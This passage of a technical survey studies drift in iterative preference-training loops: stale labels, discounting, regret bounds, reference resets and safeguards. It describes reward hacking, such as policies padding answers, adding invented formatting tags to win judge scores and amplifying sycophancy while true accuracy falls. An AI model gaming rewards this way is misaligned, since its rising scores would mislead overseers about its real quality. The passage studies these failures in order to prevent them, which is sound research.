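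Wolf and colleagues found that the gains faded after about three rounds, and that some overoptimisation remained whatever they kept when retraining. They also asked whether repeated retraining should eventually settle. A reward model is *performatively stable* if training a policy on it, labelling that policy's responses and retraining on those labels would give the same reward model. An existing theorem guarantees that retraining converges to such a model, but one of its conditions is that a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the responses.

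Policy training can violate this condition badly. In the formula for the best policy, with β = 0.0001, raising one response's reward by 0.001 multiplies its probability relative to the others by exp(10), or about 22,000. Real training stops well short of that optimum, but this doesn't guarantee convergence.

### When old labels become wrong

Wolf and colleagues used the same labeller and source of prompts throughout their experiments, so every old label stayed correct. Their result therefore doesn't show that a loop should keep old data after preferences or prompts shift. The evidence from Nie and colleagues covers changing prompts, but their guidelines stayed almost constant.

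Suppose a new labeller had taken over just before round four of the four-round loop, and made the opposite choice to the old one on some kind of comparison. If every batch contained this kind of comparison equally often, the pool would hold three old labels for each new one. The best Bradley-Terry fit would give the new labeller's choice a 25% chance, and the policy would train towards the answer the new labeller rejects. If the loop continued, the new labels would first outnumber the old ones in round seven.

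*Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control* (2026) trains a traffic controller partly on stored experience, a practice known as replay. Whenever the reward model changes, the new version recalculates every stored reward. This stops the controller from learning from two reward models at once, but it doesn't solve the problem of outdated labels, because the latest reward model may itself have trained on them.

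Most methods for forgetting old data come from research on bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards. Son and colleagues trace three approaches to this research. A sliding window keeps only the most recent data, discounting gives older data less weight, and restarting discards all earlier data. Restarts can happen on a schedule or when a statistical test detects a change.

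Discounting works for counts as well as labels. In each round, the loop multiplies the old count by a factor γ between 0 and 1, then adds the n new occurrences:

N ← γN + n

With γ = 0.9 and one occurrence per round, the count levels off at

1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10

If the response then stops appearing, the count after 20 rounds is 10 × 0.9²⁰, or about 1.2. The bonus of 1/√N rises from 0.32 to 0.91, close to the bonus of 1 for a response that has appeared once. An ordinary count that had reached 100 would stay at 100, and the bonus would stay at 0.1.

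The disadvantage is that exploration never ends. A response that appears once per round always has a bonus of at least 0.32, even if preferences are stable and thousands of labels agree about it.

### Stale evidence and noisy estimates

A smaller γ removes stale evidence faster but leaves less data to average. Suppose that ten people judge the same pair of responses in every round, and the share who choose A suddenly falls from 80% to 30%. After k more rounds, the discounted estimate of A's share is, apart from noise,

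30% + 50% × γᵏ

The effective sample size from the discussion of importance weighting, (Σw)²/Σw², gives the noise. For discounted weights it equals (1 + γ)/(1 − γ) rounds of labels:

| γ | Standard error once the estimate settles | Estimated share for A after 5 rounds | Rounds until the estimate favours B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.4 points | 32% | 2 |
| 0.9 | 3.3 points | 60% | 9 |
| 0.99 | 1.0 point | 78% | 92 |

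A sliding window of 19 rounds has the same noise as discounting with γ = 0.9. The window takes 12 rounds to favour B, compared with 9 for discounting, but after 19 rounds the old labels no longer affect it, while the discounted estimate is still almost 7 points too high.

With γ = 0.9, the effective sample size is 19 rounds of labels. If the pair then goes unjudged, the effective sample size stays at 19 because all the weights shrink by the same factor, but the discounted count falls. The estimate of people's past preference remains just as precise, and the lower count reflects the risk that their preference has since changed.

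*Can Prompt Difficulty be Online Predicted for Accelerating RL Finetuning* (2025) presents a method that estimates how hard each prompt is for a policy in training. On an arithmetic puzzle, performance was much worse without discounting older feedback, because the estimates described an earlier policy. Using only the latest feedback also hurt performance and made the estimates unstable. The method leaves discounting off for a set of mathematics problems on which training was steadier.

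Disagreement alone is a poor reason to discard labels. Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge each pair in a set. A reward model trained on every label, including the contradictory ones, was right on 70.6% of the unanimous test pairs, compared with 70.9% for a model trained only on unanimous pairs. Conflicting labels from the same period probably reflect differences between people, so only a difference between periods suggests that preferences have changed.

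### Discounting old preferences

Son and colleagues apply discounting to DPO. Their method, NS-DPO, multiplies the loss on each pair by γ^(T−t−1), where t is the time the pair was labeled and T is the current time. Many of their experiments use 100 time steps and γ = 0.95. If preferences change 20 steps before the end, the pairs labeled after the change make up 20% of the data but get about 65% of the weight.

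In one experiment, Son and colleagues labelled 10,000 UltraFeedback pairs, using the ranking model PairRM for the earlier time steps and the reward model ArmoRM for the later ones. They varied how recently the switch happened and how often the two models disagreed. When the switch was recent and the models disagreed on nearly every pair, DPO learned the old preferences. NS-DPO predicted the new preference on more than half of the test pairs, beating DPO by up to about 20 points.

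When the two models disagreed on at most 70% of the pairs, NS-DPO and DPO did about equally well. Few real changes in taste would reverse 70% of all comparisons, so discounting every label may often bring little benefit. Discounting also did no measurable harm when preferences stayed the same.

The result was clearer when preferences changed gradually. Son and colleagues took survey questions on global issues and moved the preferred answers step by step from those of people in the United States to those of people in Germany, Japan or Brazil. NS-DPO predicted over 60% of the final preferences, and ordinary DPO about 55%. Adding the time step to each prompt, so that DPO could in principle learn how preferences changed, made no meaningful difference. In a smaller synthetic problem, a sliding window reached about the same accuracy as discounting but needed more training steps.

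Some of these tests are easier than a working loop because Son and colleagues calculated γ from the known date of the change, which a developer would have to estimate from noisy labels. With a change 20 steps before the end, their formula gives γ ≈ 0.77. The experiments also use simulated changes and a fixed dataset, so they don't test whether discounting helps a policy that chooses what to explore.

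A reward model could instead adapt without retraining. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) studies reward models that infer a new set of preferences from examples in their input. The paper proves that this is impossible for unfamiliar preferences if the examples record only which response won, however much data there is. It becomes possible if the examples also record how long the person took to decide. Most preference datasets would need to add decision times before this approach could replace retraining.

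### Forgetting only where predictions fail

Someone who starts to prefer detailed answers to short ones probably still wants them to be accurate. Discounting weakens the evidence about both preferences equally. *PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) describes a system meant to forget only the preferences that have changed. The system chooses one of several existing responses to show a user, who then rates it.

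PEARL uses the matrix V from the elliptical bonus. Each rating reduces the uncertainty in the direction of the response's features, φ, as usual. If the prediction error is also larger than that user's recent average, the system restores some uncertainty in the same direction:

V⁻¹ ← V⁻¹ + η · error² · φφᵀ

For example, suppose that the features are (1, 0), the first diagonal entry of V⁻¹ is 1/101, and η = 0.01, as in the main experiments. An error of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1 adds 0.0064 to that entry, raising it from 0.0099 to 0.0163, so the pseudo-count falls from 101 to about 61. The pseudo-count at (0, 1) stays the same. If the count at (1, 0) had been 11, the same error would have lowered it only to 10.3. The rule therefore mostly affects large counts, where false confidence would otherwise last longest.

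Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy tested the method on ratings that 1,500 people gave to responses from 21 language models. After initial training, they inverted some users' ratings, so that those users' favourite responses became their least favourite. The table gives the average rating, on a scale from 0 to 1, when half the users' ratings were inverted. Choosing at random scored 0.542, and always choosing the best response would score 0.875.

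| Method | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Reward model never updated | 0.541 |
| Best sliding window | 0.560 |
| Reward model updated, no exploration | 0.601 |
| Updated, with an ordinary exploration bonus | 0.610 |
| PEARL without selective forgetting | 0.616 |
| PEARL | 0.641 |

Updating the reward model improved the average by 6 points, more than exploration and selective forgetting did together. With three-quarters of the users inverted, the reward model that was never updated scored 0.480, worse than random choice. With no users inverted, PEARL scored 0.681 and the version without exploration scored 0.684, so the extra exploration lowered the score by only 0.003.

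Discounting the counts did not perform as well as PEARL. A discount factor of 0.999 gave about the same result as PEARL without selective forgetting, and a factor of 0.99 scored about 6 points below PEARL. But these systems retrained their reward models on at most the 2,000 most recent ratings, so they were already discarding old ratings, and the comparison mostly tests how to forget counts.

The experiment does not quite match PEARL's purpose, which is to handle people who change their minds about one quality and not another. Inverting all of a user's ratings changes everything that person likes. PEARL's detector also reacts to noise, because its running average gives 70% of its weight to the latest error. It can respond to a real change after one rating, but it responds the same way to an unusual rating from a user whose tastes are stable. The forgetting rule was triggered on about 40%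 of interactions.

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), a separate language model searches the policy's responses for tricks that earn reward without improving the answers, and writes penalties against them. The system drops a penalty when the policy no longer triggers it. The trick could then return, because the reward model may still score it highly, and the language model would have to find it again. Discarding old labels carries a similar risk, because comparisons that taught the policy to avoid a trick can still be useful after the trick has disappeared from its responses.

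### Labels and counts need separate treatment

A single rule for ageing all stored data would treat very different changes alike:

| What changes | Old labels | Old counts |
|---|---|---|
| The mix of prompts | Still valid, but may need different proportions | Still valid, and low for unfamiliar prompts |
| The policy's responses | Still valid | Still valid, and low for unfamiliar responses |
| People's preferences | Invalid where preferences changed | Correct as a record of visits, but too high as a measure of current knowledge |
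| The network that supplies the features | Still valid | Need recalculating from the stored responses |

Suppose a loop runs weekly with γ = 0.9 and questions about tax returns arrive once a year. After 26 weeks without any, a label on a tax answer has only 6% of its original weight, although nobody's preferences have changed. After a full year, it has 0.4%. New labels would have to be collected every year to relearn the same preferences. Ageing a label only when newer labels arrive on similar prompts would avoid this repeated labelling, but the reward model would then be slow to reflect a real change in preferences on a subject that rarely comes up.

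After a prompt shift, it is better to keep the labels and adjust their proportions, using importance weights if the prompt frequencies are known. Nie and colleagues control the proportions when they select conversations. For instance, they let no character supply more than 3% of the sample and require at least 10% to be opening messages.

A preference shift, by contrast, calls for discounting both the old labels and the count. Suppose that 100 old labels favour A by 80 to 20, and preferences then change so that only 30% of people choose A. If the loop lowers the count but keeps the old labels at full weight, the bonus prompts new comparisons, but they barely change the reward estimate. After ten new labels, the pooled share for A is still 75%. If the loop discounts the labels but leaves the count at 100, the reward estimate rests on little current evidence, yet the bonus stays at 0.1 and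 doesn't prompt the loop to collect more.

The count used to compute the bonus should therefore be the total weight of the labels still considered reliable. Son and colleagues do the equivalent in their theory by applying the same discount to the loss and to the matrix that measures uncertainty. COPO's counter trains on each round's responses and DEPO's matrix accumulates every comparison, but neither method lowers a count because its labels have become outdated.

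To show which labels can be trusted, the same pairs need to be judged repeatedly over time. *Moral Change or Noise?* warns that many preference datasets record choices people made in a single session, which may not predict their later choices. If labellers judge a sample from each topic again and change their minds only about, say, medical advice, the loop can discount the labels and counts for that topic and keep the rest.

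### Why guarantees for fixed preferences do not carry over

The regret bounds for COPO and DEPO assume one true reward and one distribution of prompts. Under those assumptions, each label permanently narrows the confidence set, and the true reward stays inside it. If preferences change, the old labels keep the set narrow around the wrong value. Suppose 400 comparisons put the reward gap between A and B at 1, with a standard error of about 0.11. If the true gap becomes −1, it is almost 18 standard errors from the estimate. B's optimistic reward relative to A is then far below its true value, so the argument for optimism fails.

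Regret needs a new definition, because these bounds compare the loop with the best fixed policy, and after a change there may be no fixed policy worth matching. *ANACONDA* (2022) gives an example with two options, where the first is better for half of the rounds and the second is better for the other half. A learner that always picks the first option does about as well as any fixed choice, but it picks the worse option in half of all rounds. Dynamic regret is stricter because it compares the learner with the best option in each round.

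Saha and Gupta (2021), in *Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits*, prove such a bound for a learner that sees only which of two options wins. With K options, T rounds and S changes in preference, the regret grows roughly as

√(SKT)

For ten options and 10,000 rounds, Saha and Gupta's regret bound is about 320 with one preference change and 3,200 with 100 changes, leaving out constants and logarithms. If preferences change at a constant rate, the number of changes S grows in proportion to the number of rounds T, and the bound on average regret per round stops falling. Saha and Gupta also treat every option separately, so for a language model the number of options K would be the number of possible responses.

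The bound for NS-DPO handles large numbers of responses by assuming a linear reward. It splits the error into a learning part, which comes from having limited data, and a tracking part, which comes from changing preferences. With n labels and a total change of at most B in the reward weights, the shortfall is at most proportional to

√B / n^(1/4)

Halving the bound takes 16 times as many labels, whereas comparable bounds for stationary preferences shrink as 1/√n and need only four times as many. If preferences drift at a steady rate while labels arrive at a steady rate, B and n grow together and the bound gets larger over time, so collecting data for longer doesn't improve the guarantee.

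The old proof also fails with discounting, because COPO's bound requires the bonuses to shrink enough that their total grows only as √T. For a response that appears once per round, ordinary bonuses add up to about 200 over 10,000 rounds. With γ = 0.9, each bonus levels off at 0.32, so the total reaches about 3,200.

A prompt shift does less damage because the true reward stays inside the confidence set, but the average uncertainty changes. Suppose the bonus is 0.5 for medical questions and 0.05 for everything else. If medical questions make up 1% of prompts, the average bonus is about 0.05, but if they grow to 60%, it is 0.32. A guarantee for the old mix of prompts can therefore hold even when the reward estimates for medical questions are very uncertain. After the shift, the loop needs new labels on medical questions, and it can keep all the old ones.

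## How can the loop drift while its own scores rise?

An exploration bonus shrinks as labels accumulate, whether or not the labels are right. Counts and confidence sets measure estimation error, the gap between the reward model and the labeller. More labels from the same labeller reduce this error but not the labeller's bias, which is the gap between what the labeller prefers and what the developer intended.

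Suppose a policy answers every question in one of two styles. Plain answers are truly worth 1.0, and padded answers, which add needless detail, are worth 0.8. The labeller scores plain answers correctly but gives padded ones 1.3. The policy starts by using each style half the time and trains with β = 0.1. Relative to plain answers, the formula for the best policy multiplies the probability of padded ones by exp(0.3/0.1), or about 20:

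| | Before training | After one round |
|---|---|---|
| Padded answers | 50% | 95% |
| Labeller's average score | 1.15 | 1.29 |
| True average value | 0.90 | 0.81 |

The reward model in this example matches the labeller exactly, so estimation error does not contribute to the drift. With the true rewards, the same training would have cut padding to 12%.

Collecting more comparisons between the two styles makes the loop more certain of the wrong answer. The true reward gap between padded and plain is −0.2, but the labeller's choices point to +0.3:

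| Comparisons | Typical 95% range for the estimated gap | Count bonus, 1/√N |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | −0.49 to 1.09 | 0.20 |
| 100 | −0.10 to 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 10,000 | 0.26 to 0.34 | 0.01 |

With 25 comparisons, the range still includes the true gap. With 10,000, it is narrow and wrong, and the bonus has almost vanished.

### When does training amplify a bias?

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, study the tendency to agree with a user's false belief. They assume unlimited labels, which removes sampling noise, and ask when training still makes the problem worse. Suppose a share p of the starting policy's answers have some unwanted trait. The best policy under the usual KL penalty changes that share by

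p(1 − p) · (m₁ − m₀) / Z

where m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over answers with the trait, m₀ is the same average over answers without it, and Z is the average over all answers. The trait spreads exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. In the padding example, the formula gives an increase of 45 percentage points.

When β is large, so that optimisation is weak, whether agreement rises or falls depends only on whether agreeing or correcting answers have the higher average reward. Shapira and colleagues trace that difference to comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. If the Bradley-Terry model fits people's preferences, agreement gets the higher average reward when its average log-odds of winning are positive. Agreement can win most comparisons and still get the lower average reward. For example, if it wins 60% of the time in nine-tenths of these pairs but only 1% of the time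 in the rest, it wins 54% of comparisons overall, yet its average log-odds are about −0.09, so weak optimisation would reduce it.

One study measured how often real reward models favour agreement with the user. It added a user's mistaken belief, such as a suggested wrong answer, to factual questions. A language model wrote 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each question, and public reward models scored them. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions.

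They then used best-of-n sampling with an ordinary instruction-tuned model. Larger values of n produced more agreement on questions where the reward model favoured agreement and less on the others. This supports the predicted mechanism, although the test involved only one round of selection and no retraining.

### Resetting the reference model

A loop that makes each new policy the next reference model measures its KL penalty from a moving point. If every round reaches its exact optimum, the first two rounds give

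π₁ ∝ π₀ · exp(r₁/β)

π₂ ∝ π₁ · exp(r₂/β) ∝ π₀ · exp((r₁ + r₂)/β)

Continuing in the same way, the policy after T rounds is

π_T ∝ π₀ · exp((r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T)/β)

*Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025) derives this formula for a model trained in stages. If the reward is the same in every round, the exponent is Tr/β, so T rounds have the same effect as one round with a penalty of β/T. Because COPO resets its reference, three ideal rounds would act like one round with a third of the penalty. DEPO keeps its reference fixed, so its departures from that reference do not add up this way.

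A penalty that looks cautious in each round can therefore allow a large change overall. These are the results for the padding example with β = 1, ten times the earlier penalty, and a reset after every round:

| Rounds | Padded answers | Labeller's average score | True average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.15 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 57% | 1.17 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 82% | 1.25 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 95% | 1.29 | 0.81 |

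With a fixed reference, the share of padded answers would stay at 57% however many rounds the loop ran. With resets, the KL divergence in each round is at most about 0.011, but after ten rounds the divergence from the original policy is 0.50. A developer who monitors only the current round's penalty would miss most of the drift.

With resets, labeller bias also accumulates faster than random estimation error if each refresh uses new labels. The random errors partly cancel, so their sum over T rounds grows roughly as √T, while the bias points the same way every time and its sum grows as T. Suppose the labeller overstates the gap by 0.5, as in the example, and each round's estimate also has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. After 16 rounds, the bias has added 8 to the summed rewards, while the sum of the random errors has a standard deviation of 2.

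The same arithmetic can make resets look attractive. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) shows that repeated rounds can make a rare but high-scoring group of answers common. If the group starts with a share p₀ and scores γ above everything else, its share after k exact rounds is

1 / [1 + ((1 − p₀)/p₀) · exp(−kγ/β)]

With γ = 0.3 and β = 0.1, a group that starts at a 1% share grows to 17%, 80% and then 99% over three rounds. This is useful if the high-scoring answers are correct, but if a biased labeller favours padded answers, they spread at the same rate.

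### Do resets cause drift in practice?

Real training stops short of the exact optimum, and the evidence on resets is mixed. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained four models to summarise Reddit posts using a learned reward model. Resetting the reference raised a 1-billion-parameter model's win rate against human summaries from 62.2% to 78.1%. It also helped two of the other models and made almost no difference to the fourth.

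Lowering β did not reproduce the gain from resets, although the two changes are equivalent at the exact optimum. Ackermann and colleagues suggest that long training between resets moves the policy to flatter regions, where small changes in its parameters barely affect the reward. In one run, the reward model's predictions became more accurate as training settled after each reset.

On a set of general instructions, resets had slightly lower win rates than an ordinary KL penalty for two of the three model sizes: 27.1% against 27.6% at 1.5 billion parameters, and 49.2% against 52.8% at 3 billion. Resets also gave DPO little or no benefit on the summaries, which matters for COPO because it combines DPO with resets.

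In both experiments, the same model supplied the labels and judged the results. The tests can therefore show that resets reduce estimation error, but any bias learned from the labeller would count as success.

*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) tests a different feedback loop. Each cycle used DPO to train the model to prefer responses from the previous cycle's model over responses from the initial model. Neither of the two personality traits tested in this setting grew stronger when every cycle restarted from the initial model and used it as the reference. Training a model on its own earlier outputs therefore does not always amplify its traits, at least when every cycle starts from the same model.

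### Can exploration make a labelling error worse?

A novelty bonus can bring an unwanted style into the training data, and a biased labeller can then keep it there. Bai and colleagues suspected that COPO's bonus made the model's answers longer. Extra length alone would stop being novel after enough rounds. But if the labeller is biased towards long answers, training on its choices would continue to favour them after the bonus has shrunk.

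Suppose 1% of the policy's answers are padded. With β = 0.1 and the biased labeller, one round of training raises this share to 17%. If an exploration bonus first brings the share to 10%, the same round raises it to 69%. With an accurate labeller, the round would reduce the 10% to 1.5%, and the exploration would have done no lasting harm. How safe it is to explore a new style therefore depends on how well the labeller can judge that style.

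Exploration is more helpful when an early mistake has made the policy almost stop giving a good answer. Suppose an answer would win 60% of comparisons against the alternative but wins only three of its first ten. The chance of three or fewer wins is about 5%. The estimated reward gap is then −0.85, while the true gap is +0.41. With β = 0.1, training reduces the answer's share of responses from 50% to 0.02%, or about one in 4,800, so the loop will rarely collect the labels that could correct the estimate.

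An optimistic reward can prevent this. Adding one standard error, about 0.69, to the estimated gap leaves the answer with a 17% share, and further comparisons would soon show how good it really is. Zhang and colleagues warn that such errors may last for many rounds, but they do not measure how often they do.

Resetting the reference to the current policy slows recovery. If later labels correct the estimated gap to +0.41, a loop with a fixed reference can restore the answer to a 98% share in one exact round, but a loop that has made the damaged policy its reference raises that share from 0.02% to only 1.2%. Wolf and colleagues also found that overoptimised policies were hard to recover.

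### Losing the best answer under a correct reward

A policy can abandon its best answer even if every score is right. Suppose the policy gives the best answer, worth 1.0, a 10% chance, a good answer worth 0.9 an 80% chance, and a worthless one a 10% chance. The average reward is 0.82. If each answer has its own adjustable score, a small step of ordinary policy-gradient training changes that score in proportion to the answer's probability times its advantage over the average:

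| Answer | Reward | Probability | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1.0 | 10% | +0.018 |
| Good | 0.9 | 80% | +0.064 |
| Worthless | 0 | 10% | −0.082 |

The good answer gains more because the policy writes it more often. After rescaling, the best answer's probability falls, although the average reward rises.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* that this loss can be extreme. In their example, the starting model gives the best answer at least about one time in six. Training makes that answer exponentially rare before eventually recovering it, while the average reward rises throughout. The gradients are exact, so sampling noise does not cause the collapse. A KL penalty towards the starting model doesn't prevent it, because a penalty weak enough to allow the final improvement is also too weak to stop the answer from becoming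 rare first.

Their remedy is to use a strong penalty and reset the reference after each round. If every round reaches its exact optimum, the shortfall from the highest possible reward after T rounds is at most

β · log(C) / T

where C is the average number of samples that the starting model needs to produce a best answer. With C = 6, β = 1 and ten rounds, the bound is about 0.18. Huang and colleagues also prove that the policy keeps its best answers when each round comes close enough to the optimum.

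But "best" means highest-scoring under the given reward. If the labeller overrates padding, the theorem guarantees that the loop will find and keep padded answers. A developer deciding whether to reset the reference has to weigh the risk of losing good answers during training against that of accumulating the labeller's bias.

### Drift without a biased labeller

The policy writes the answers that the labeller compares, so it determines which differences the labels can reveal. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) shows that this can cause drift even if the labeller doesn't favour the unwanted trait.

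A 7-billion-parameter model was trained to give two kinds of response to prompts containing "can you": good ones that mentioned "AI" and poor ones that did not. GPT-4.1 ranked the responses by helpfulness and harmlessness. When responses were otherwise similar, it preferred the one without "AI" 79.4% of the time.

The labels still favoured the keyword, because the better responses contained it. Only the preferred response mentioned "AI" in 41.21% of the training pairs, and only the rejected response did in 0.12%. A survey of human labellers found a similar imbalance, 36.05% against 1.31%. The resulting reward model scored the response with the keyword higher in 76.9% of new pairs with otherwise similar content. Training with either PPO or DPO raised the share of responses containing the keyword from about 19% to nearly 100%, and win rates rose too.

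More comparisons of the same two kinds would not separate quality from the keyword. The loop would need good responses without the keyword, or poor responses with it. Exploration could help fill this gap in coverage if the policy can produce the missing combinations and the counter's features distinguish them. Hahm and colleagues did not test an exploration bonus.

In a test of whether external reward models would help, all four preferred responses without the keyword "AI" when the content was similar. Best-of-n sampling with these models still selected more responses that contained the keyword, because it could only select from what the policy wrote, and the policy's good responses usually mentioned "AI".

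Even when responses with the keyword were only slightly better, choosing the best of 16 raised their share from 11.0% to 33.2%. The share did not rise when responses with and without the keyword had similar quality. In another experiment, a preference dataset in which 5% of pairs carried the bias produced about as much amplification as the original biased dataset.

Repeated rounds eventually reduced the problem. Hahm and colleagues ran five rounds, each time adding labels on responses from the previous round's best model, then retraining from the initial model. The keyword spread rapidly in the first three rounds, more slowly in the fourth, and much less in the fifth. By then, both responses in most added pairs contained the keyword, so the reward model no longer learned to favour it from those pairs. But quality also improved more slowly in the fifth round.

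They deliberately built their starting model to link quality with the bias, and they leave open whether ordinary training produces such strong links. But they also show that the biased reward model can affect other models. PPO with biased preference data raised the keyword's share from 10.0% to 21.4% in one ordinary model and from 11.0% to 15.0% in another.

### When the labeller marks its own work

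The labeller's scores can't reveal its own bias. In the original padding example, the trained policy would beat the starting policy 53% of the time when judged by the labeller, but 48% of the time when judged by the true values. Testing on new prompts would not help, because the same biased labeller would judge the results.

Lambert and Calandra warned in *The Alignment Ceiling* that the reward model, policy training and evaluation can contaminate one another unless researchers isolate them. DEPO also beat online DPO on AlpacaEval 2.0, so its lead does not depend only on the training labeller's judgments, though different judges can still share preferences for length or style.

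Ackermann and colleagues demonstrated this drift directly by training models on school mathematics problems, where a rule can check the answers. A language model judge saw the correct answer and rated each response from 1 to 5. Without regularisation, a half-billion-parameter policy's ratings climbed while its true accuracy peaked early and then fell. It had learned to add excessive brackets and invented formatting tags. In a run with a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, accuracy fell from 37.5% before training to 1.9% afterwards.

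Errors in the evaluation software have the same effect. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports that one bug reversed some labels while a system was automatically improving an agent, and the resulting agent scored better but did its task worse. Another bug led the system to promote a prompt that had lost most of its content. Each bug would have produced one wrong number in a single evaluation, but the loop kept optimising for whatever the faulty evaluator rewarded.

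### Safeguards and their costs

No single safeguard covers every route to drift:

| Safeguard | What it addresses | Main cost or limit | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random human audits | Labeller bias | Human time; auditors may share the bias | Proposed |
| Independent evaluator | Evaluation by the labeller | Another judge, with its own biases | Tested; reveals drift but does not prevent it |
| Fixed reference model | Accumulated departure | Limits good changes as well as bad ones | Tested, with mixed results |
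| Length control | Extra length that earns reward or novelty | Can penalise useful detail; misses other traits | Used in evaluation; a similar penalty on agreement reduced it |
| Stopping rule | Quality that rises and then falls | Gives up later gains; needs a reliable score | Used, but these papers do not isolate its effect |

Human audits should include randomly chosen pairs. If the loop sends auditors only pairs its reward models disagree on, the auditors will miss errors that the models share. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends periodic audits and calibration tasks for labellers whose standards change over time. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes an audit for errors that arise as a labeller's state changes during the work.

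The number of pairs an audit needs depends on how the pairs are chosen. In the padding example, the labeller prefers padded answers in 57% of mixed pairs, and accurate auditors would prefer them in 45%. An audit needs about 125 mixed pairs for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Before training, half of random pairs are mixed, so 250 pairs are enough. After one round, only 9% of the policy's pairs are mixed, so the audit needs about 1,400 pairs. Pairing the new policy's answers with the starting policy's brings the number back to about 250.

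Auditors can also repeat the labeller's mistake. People may prefer an answer that agrees with their own false belief, and Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this is worse when the person who asks the question also labels the answers. Using separate labellers might help, but they did not test this. The keyword experiment shows another limit, because human labellers chose the better responses and so favoured the keyword too. To find this problem, an audit has to test the reward model on pairs that differ only in the suspected trait.

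An independent evaluator works best when it uses a different kind of evidence, such as a rule that checks the final answer. Its scores must also stay out of training. If a developer repeatedly chooses settings that raise the independent score, the loop starts to optimise for that evaluator's errors as well.

*Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) treats the choice between a fixed and an updated reference model as a way to control the strength of regularisation. A fixed reference keeps every round's search around the initial policy, while an updated one limits each step but lets the total distance from that policy grow. Even a fixed reference limits drift only if β is large enough. In the padding example with β = 0.1, a single round made 95% of answers padded.

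Length control can act on the evaluation or on the reward. AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate corrects the evaluation, but leaves the training reward unchanged. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest change to the reward that stops a trait from spreading, which is to subtract

β · log(m₁/m₀)

from the reward of each answer with the trait, whenever m₁ is larger than m₀. In the padding example, this penalty is 0.3. It makes the two styles score equally and keeps padding at 50%, but doesn't reduce it to the 12% that accurate rewards would produce. They did not test the formula. They cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced agreement under best-of-n sampling. Any such penalty needs a reliable detector for the trait, and training may learn to exploit the detector's errors.

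Stopping early helps when true quality first rises and then falls, as it did in the mathematics experiment. It helps less when the labeller is wrong from the start, as in the padding example, where the true value falls from the first update. The score that triggers the stop matters too. In their experiment on general instructions, Ackermann and colleagues used the training win rate to decide when to stop, and the same model supplied both the labels and the final judgements. That rule can detect when a policy does poorly by the labeller's judgement, but it can't detect bias in that judgement.

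More elaborate changes to the reward model have not solved the problem. Hahm and colleagues tested three designs meant to resist reward exploitation. With the first, which averages the parameters of several reward models, the keyword's share still reached 100%. The other two kept the share to at most 59% and 67%, but their win rates reached only 64% and 70%, compared with over 90% for the averaged model. Hahm and colleagues also tried to detect the bias by checking whether responses formed separate high-reward and low-reward clusters. The check flagged 50 of 200 prompts for the biased model and two for an ordinary one, but its false-positive rate was 56%.

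In the mathematics experiment with the language model as judge, gradient regularisation, which penalises large policy gradients, brought the 1.5-billion-parameter policy to 67.8% accuracy, compared with 55.5% for a KL penalty. It steers training away from narrow peaks in the reward, which are often errors. Ackermann and colleagues warn that it could also favour a broad region where the reward is wrong. A labeller that overrates every padded answer could create such a region.
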